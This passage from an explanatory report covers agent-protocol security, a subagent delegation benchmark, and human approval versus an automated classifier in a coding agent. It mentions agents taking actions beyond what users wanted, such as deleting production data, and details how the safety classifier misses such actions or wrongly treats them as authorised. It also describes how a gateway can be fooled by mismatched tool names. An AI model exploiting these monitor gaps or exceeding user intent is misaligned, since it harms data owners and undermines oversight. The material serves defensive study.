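The draft is much more specific about what each receiver should check. An MCP server has to treat every argument as untrusted, even from a known client. For every fetch, it has to check the actual network address at the moment of connection and again after every redirect, because a domain name can lead to a harmless address during an earlier check and to an internal one a moment later. Syed also recommends network restrictions outside the server's code, which still apply if a developer forgets a check. A2A has a comparable rule for notifications. An agent should refuse to send them to private network addresses, and the recipient must confirm that it created the task.

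Checks can also fail when two programs read different parts of a request. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) mentions mismatches between the headers and body of an MCP message, both of which now contain the tool's name. A security gateway that reads only the headers could approve `get_weather` while the server runs a different tool named in the body. The server can prevent this by rejecting any request in which the two names differ.

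Syed's draft has no official standing. The task force listed it as an individual submission, and its six-month term ended on 3 December 2026. It also forbids tool calls before the opening handshake, a rule that is out of date because the July revision abolished the handshake. For now, developers will have to make most of these checks themselves. Kale notes that MCP's new deprecation policy keeps the July changes in place until at least mid-2027.

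### Delegation without an attacker

It is easier to limit what each agent can do within one harness, because the same software starts every agent and controls its tools. *MS-EVAL* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used such a harness to test whether subagents help when nobody is attacking. The main agent could call on a planner and six kinds of specialist. Four kinds, such as the financial analyst, could only read, and the other two could also make changes.

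The benchmark, published in October, has 166 tasks from eight fields, including course management, online retail and railways. The researchers specified an ideal division of labour for each task. For example, a presentation that surveys research papers uses nine subagents in three rounds. Subagents are needed in 89 tasks, and the main agent is efficient enough alone in the other 77. Every agent had a context of 128,000 tokens and at most 100 steps.

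Eight models attempted the tasks with and without subagents. The last two columns, calculated from the published ratios, compare success on the tasks where a model delegated and cost on the subset of those tasks that it solved.

| Model | Failed to delegate when it should have | Delegated needlessly | Change in success rate | Cost compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 50.5 per cent | 16.8 per cent | +29 per cent | 1.0 times |
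| Qwen3.8-Max | 15.7 per cent | 59.7 per cent | +19 per cent | 1.6 times |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 26.9 per cent | 50.6 per cent | +5 per cent | 2.1 times |
| GLM-5.3 | 8.9 per cent | 64.9 per cent | +3 per cent | 1.5 times |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 16.8 per cent | 57.1 per cent | +2 per cent | 2.0 times |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.3 per cent | 29.8 per cent | −15 per cent | 1.9 times |
| MiniMax-M3 | 79.7 per cent | 9.0 per cent | −25 per cent | 1.7 times |
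| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 per cent | 93.5 per cent | −26 per cent | 2.6 times |

GPT-5.6 Sol delegated almost everything, and its success rate fell by a quarter on the tasks where it did so. Subagents raised its average cost per task by $4.20 across the whole benchmark. Kimi-K3 delegated in only 57 tasks and gained the most. With subagents available, its success rate across all tasks rose by 10.2 percentage points, as did Qwen3.8-Max's. Qwen3.8-Max cost $1.00 more per task, while Kimi-K3 cost $0.40 less.

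Ding and colleagues conclude that subagents suit most open models and that closed models do better without them. The test included only two closed models, so the evidence for this contrast is weak. The harness may also favour Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3, because it builds on Kimi-Code, another Moonshot product.

The researchers rank the models by multiplying two scores. The first measures how well the subagents' jobs match the ideal plan. The second averages the effects on success, number of steps and cost, with 50 per cent meaning no difference. GLM-5.3 came first with 24.6 per cent, followed by Qwen3.8-Max with 22.7 per cent. Kimi-K3 came fourth with 17.9 per cent (0.341 × 0.526) because it often departed from the plan.

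Even an ideal plan isn't always worth following, because good delegation in this benchmark mainly improved speed. In a separate comparison, which used general-purpose subagents instead of specialists, the researchers gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash the ideal plan for each task. Its index rose from 11.6 to 39.1 per cent. It needed about 13 per cent fewer sequential steps than when working alone, but it solved no more tasks and cost 3.2 times as much.

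Ding and colleagues also compared each model's two attempts at every task. Access to subagents helped in 625 cases and hurt in 703, counting changes in cost and efficiency as well as success. In 559 of these 1,328 cases, the main agent never used a subagent, so the difference came from its altered instructions or from chance. Of the other 769 cases, access helped in 320 and hurt in 449.

Delegation helped mostly by keeping bulky material out of the main agent's context (148 cases) or allowing work in parallel (129). In 124 of the harmful cases, the task still succeeded, but needless delegation made it more expensive. Accuracy fell mainly because subagents' failures carried over into the final result, which happened in more than half of the cases where a model succeeded alone but failed with subagents. Errors spread in much the same way through the teams in the 95 failed runs.

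Verifying the subagent's identity and narrowing its token would not catch such a failure, because the subagent is the expected one and acts within its permissions. The main agent has to check the work, for instance by opening a spreadsheet that the subagent reports as finished. Each check adds to the main agent's context some of the material that delegation was meant to keep out.

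## Human approval over long runs: permission prompts in Claude Code

A main agent has to check its subagents' work, but it also needs checking itself. In many products, the user does this through approval prompts. That works for a handful of calls, but over hundreds, people tend to stop reading what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic has published figures on this from Claude Code, its coding agent. Since August 2026, a second model has replaced most of Claude Code's prompts by default on several plans.

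### What MCP leaves to the host

The first version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), from November 2024, recommended that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and the July 2026 revision kept that recommendation. The specification also recommends that applications show which tools the model can use, indicate when it calls one, and ask for confirmation. The client should display a call's arguments before sending them, so the user can notice if they contain private data, and it should log calls for audits.

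Permission prompts are optional in MCP. The host decides which calls need one, what it contains and how long an approval lasts. According to TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol*, the specification states that the protocol can't enforce consent. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warned in May 2026 that approved servers can often change without another prompt, as in a rug pull.

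### Five ways to grant permission

Claude Code offers several settings, which differ in how much the user has to do:

| Setting | What happens before an action | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Ask each time | The user confirms every file change and shell command | Constant interruptions |
| Allow rules | Listed actions, such as running a code formatter, go ahead without a prompt | A broad rule permits almost anything |
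| Sandbox | The action runs in an isolated environment | Each new ability needs configuring, and network access breaks the isolation |
| Auto mode | A classifier, here a second model, blocks actions that look dangerous or unauthorised | The classifier makes mistakes |
| Bypass | Nothing | No protection |

The first setting, which was the default until August, prevents users from starting a large task and walking away. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes it as purposefully conservative.

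Allow rules can be broader than they look. A rule that permits any command beginning with `python` also permits scripts that delete files or send data anywhere. Auto mode therefore suspends such rules.

Auto mode also lets many actions skip the classifier, including reading and searching files. Edits inside the project folder skip it too, because the user can review them later through version control. The classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands, web requests, calls to external tools and subagent launches.

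### A run of three hundred calls

Suppose an agent spends three hours tidying up an online shop's software. Of its 300 tool calls, 180 read local files, 90 edit files in the project folder and 30 run commands that change something. With a prompt for every write, the user has to answer 120 prompts, one every 90 seconds on average. At ten seconds each, they take only 20 minutes, but the interruptions mean the user can hardly concentrate on anything else during the three hours. In auto mode, the classifier would check the 30 commands, and the user would normally see no prompts.

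If the writes are evenly spread, the user has answered about 70 prompts by call 180. The next one might look like this:

```
Run this command?

psql "$DATABASE_URL" -f cleanup.sql

[Yes]  [Yes, and don't ask again]  [No]
```

The command applies the instructions in the file `cleanup.sql` to a database. To judge it, the user would need to know several things that the prompt doesn't contain:

| Question | Where the answer is |
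|---|---|
| Is this the staging or the production database? | In a settings file that the agent read at call 20 |
| What will the command delete? | In `cleanup.sql`, which the agent wrote at call 140 and changed at call 171 |
| Did the user ask for this? | In the original request, which was to remove test accounts |
| Has the command already run once? | Perhaps nowhere, if an attempt at call 176 timed out |
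| Can anyone restore the data? | In the database provider's backup settings |

Finding the answers might take three minutes. If every prompt took that long, the user would spend six hours supervising a three-hour run. A host could make the decision easier by showing the name of the database and the number of records the command would delete.

### What users do with the prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval.

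Many users also avoid the prompts altogether. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands, and many of these rules were as broad as the Python one. Sixty-two per cent had used the bypass setting or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that as users gain experience, they more often let Claude work without approving each action, but they also interrupt it more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 per cent. Experienced users interrupted Claude in about 9 per cent of turns (the stretches of work between Claude starting and stopping), compared with 5 per cent for new users.

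The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1 per cent of turns lasted at least about 25 minutes in late September 2025 and more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, after which that threshold fell somewhat. With auto mode, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when needed. The figures fit that explanation, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. People who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). These categories don't show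 how often a user stopped something dangerous.

The turn lengths don't show how long agents ran unsupervised either, since the user may have been watching the whole time. All these figures come from one company's product, which people use mostly for programming.

### Inattentive users or safe requests

A 97 per cent approval rate may mean that users don't read the prompts, or that nearly all requests are safe. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who rejects every dangerous request and nothing else approves 99.9 per cent, and a user who never looks approves 100 per cent, so the approval rate barely distinguishes them. The comparison with plans doesn't show which explanation is right, because users can reject a safe plan if they prefer a different design.

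A better test is to show people a request known to be dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

The testers rejected the command in 143 cases (13.6 per cent), while auto mode blocked it in 937 (89 per cent). Of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, the testers had stopped only six, so a second check by equally inattentive people would have added little. The testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 per cent early in the session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. In the run of 300 calls, the user would have passed 50 prompts well before call 180.

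This is much stronger evidence of approval fatigue than the approval rate, though it may exaggerate the problem. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so a mistake had no consequences for them, and someone whose customer data is at risk may read more carefully. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers and auto mode rejected harmless commands in this study, and a reviewer who rejected everything would have scored 100 per cent.

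### A classifier in place of the user

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier evaluation in 2026, when the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. This prevents the agent from persuading it to make a bad decision and keeps out instructions planted in web pages or files. Probes screen the tool results separately.

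The restriction can leave the classifier without relevant information. In the example, the classifier could check `cleanup.sql` because the agent wrote the file in earlier tool calls. But if the agent learned which database it was using only by reading a settings file, the classifier wouldn't have that information.

The check has two stages. A fast filter errs on the side of blocking, and the model reasons in detail only about the actions that the filter flags. Anthropic tested this on three sets of actions:

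| Actions | Sample | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees | 10,000 | Wrongly blocked | 8.5 per cent | 0.4 per cent |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | Missed | 6.6 per cent | 17 per cent |
| Invented attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | Missed | 1.8 per cent | 5.7 per cent |

The second stage removed nearly all the false alarms but let more dangerous actions through. The 17 per cent miss rate is the most relevant figure for everyday mistakes. It is also the least certain, because it is based on only 52 actions, and the true rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to.

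A false alarm does little harm on a long run. At a false alarm rate of 0.4 per cent, 300 calls would produce about one. The agent receives the reason for the block and can try a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code asks the user, or ends the run if nobody is there to ask. Cursor has a similar mode. Its classifier blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it checks, and about 7 per cent of chats are interrupted at least once.

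The classifier also checks work that the agent hands to a subagent. Inside the subagent, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so anything the main agent asks for would appear to be authorised by the user. Auto mode compares the instruction with the user's request before the subagent starts, and reviews the subagent's actions when it finishes.

Later tests gave mixed results. In a two-week pilot, the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding runs. Anthropic used some of them to improve the classifier, and the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent across those attacks and a held-out set. In an outside test on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, the classifier missed 81 per cent of the actions it should have stopped, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*.

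Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of the auto-mode sessions. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. But a model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions.

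The results support using auto mode instead of prompts that people don't read, and support it even more strongly over running without any checks. They don't show that it is better than careful review. Anthropic still recommends that users personally check high-stakes changes to production systems, like those made at PocketOS and SaaStr.

### Plans, limits and later review

A person can also supervise a long run without approving each action:

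| Method | What the person judges | Prompts in the run of 300 calls | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving actions | Each change, just before it happens | 120 | Attention fades, and the prompt lacks context |
| Approving a plan | The intended steps, before work starts | 1, or more if the plan changes | The agent may depart from the plan |
| Setting limits | What the agent may reach or do | None, unless it needs more access | Somebody has to foresee the danger |
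| Reviewing afterwards | The results and the log | None | It comes too late for irreversible actions |

A plan is easier to judge than a list of commands because it describes what the agent intends to achieve. But a user who approves the step "remove the test accounts" hasn't approved removing them from a particular database. The approval also doesn't restrict the agent unless software compares its later actions with the plan. And at tool call 120, the agent will learn things that nobody knew when the user approved the plan.

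Limits on what an agent may do don't depend on a person paying attention. Auto mode includes a few, which Anthropic calls hard denies. For instance, the classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks. Companies can add more rules. Because a model applies these rules, they are less reliable than an access token that doesn't permit the action.

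The user could review the 90 file edits afterwards, since they can be read together and reversed through version control. The host could then prompt only for actions that can't be undone. In the February analysis of calls through Anthropic's API, Claude classified only 0.8 per cent of actions as irreversible. At that rate, the run of 300 calls would need two or three prompts instead of 120, few enough that the user might read them. But the host would have to recognise irreversible actions reliably, and MCP's hints about which tools are destructive may be wrong.

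### Following one call across servers

Anyone who reviews a run afterwards needs a record of it, but a long run leaves entries in many places: the host's log, several MCP servers and the services behind them. Trace identifiers connect these entries. The client adds one to the `_meta` block of each request:

```json
"_meta": {
  "traceparent": "00-7c1e5a90d2b84f36a1c09e7f5b3d2846-3fa9c1d27e60b485-01"
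}
```

The value follows W3C Trace Context, a general web standard, and has four parts. The first is the format's version. The second, a long number, identifies the whole trace and stays the same throughout. The third, a shorter number, identifies the step, or span, that sent this request. The last indicates whether the sender is recording the trace.

When an MCP server receives the request, it records its own span under the same trace number and notes the sender's span as the parent. If it then queries a database, it passes on the trace number with its own span number. Monitoring software can later assemble the spans into a tree:

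```
Agent's run
└─ Call 180: run_sql
   └─ MCP server: handle the request
      └─ Database: delete 4,100 rows
```

Some libraries already did this before the July revision. MCP's proposal on the subject standardized the field names because a trace breaks if two programs use different ones. The protocol doesn't create the records. MCP's official Ruby library passes the identifiers through unchanged, but developers have to connect it to their own monitoring software, as MCP's *Server Context* explains. A server that ignores the identifier leaves a gap in the trace.

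Even a complete trace omits the purpose of an action. The tree above shows that call 180 led to the deletion of 4,100 rows. It doesn't show that the user wanted only test accounts removed, that the agent treated the environment as staging, or whether the person who clicked "Yes" had read the command. A related field, `baggage`, can carry extra information such as the task name, but the sender writes it and the protocol doesn't verify it.

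A host could partly close this gap by storing the user's original request, the exact text of each permission prompt and the user's answer under the same trace number. The agent's own explanation is a poor substitute for these records, as the Replit incident showed.

The NSA found that many MCP implementations keep no logs or record only minimal technical data. It recommends logging every call with its exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a cryptographic fingerprint of the result. With the fingerprint, an investigator could check whether someone has altered a stored result.

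### Official guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is planning a project on how organisations identify agents and control their access. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper for the project by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), came out in February. NIST's AI centre, CAISI, also invited companies in finance, health care and education to listening sessions. According to the law firm Pillsbury, their feedback will inform future standards and possible guidance.

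National cybersecurity agencies have gone further. On 1 May, as CISA (2026) announced, six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance. ASD's ACSC's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), named here after the Australian agency that led the work, recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. Its main advice on permissions and oversight is as follows:

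- A person should approve high-impact actions in advance, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records.
- The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, and the agent should not.
- Agents should receive credentials for privileged actions only when they need them, and should not be able to change their own permissions.
- Agents should have no write access to logs, and any request to delete a log should wait for a person's approval.
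- Organisations should increase an agent's independence gradually and reduce it again after failures.

The agencies don't ask for a prompt before every action, so their advice doesn't conflict with Anthropic's objection that requiring one would add friction without necessarily improving safety. Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, but its study of testers supports the objection.

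Auto mode fits the guidance less well when an action has a high impact. Anthropic and the customer write the rules, which satisfies the advice that the agent shouldn't decide when approval is necessary. But another model applies those rules, and it may let a high-impact action proceed because it classifies the action as already authorised by the user. In Anthropic's tests, this kind of error caused most of the misses the company examined. An organisation that wants to follow the guidance strictly would need a fixed rule that always sends high-impact actions to a person.

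The agencies also want organisations to assign responsibility for an agent's errors clearly and to define legal accountability in their policies. They warn that this is difficult when several agents contribute to a decision and each keeps its own log. If the command at call 180 deletes real customers' records, responsibility might lie with the user who clicked "Yes", the administrator who gave the agent access to production, or the company that designed the permission prompt. The guidance leaves that decision to each organisation.
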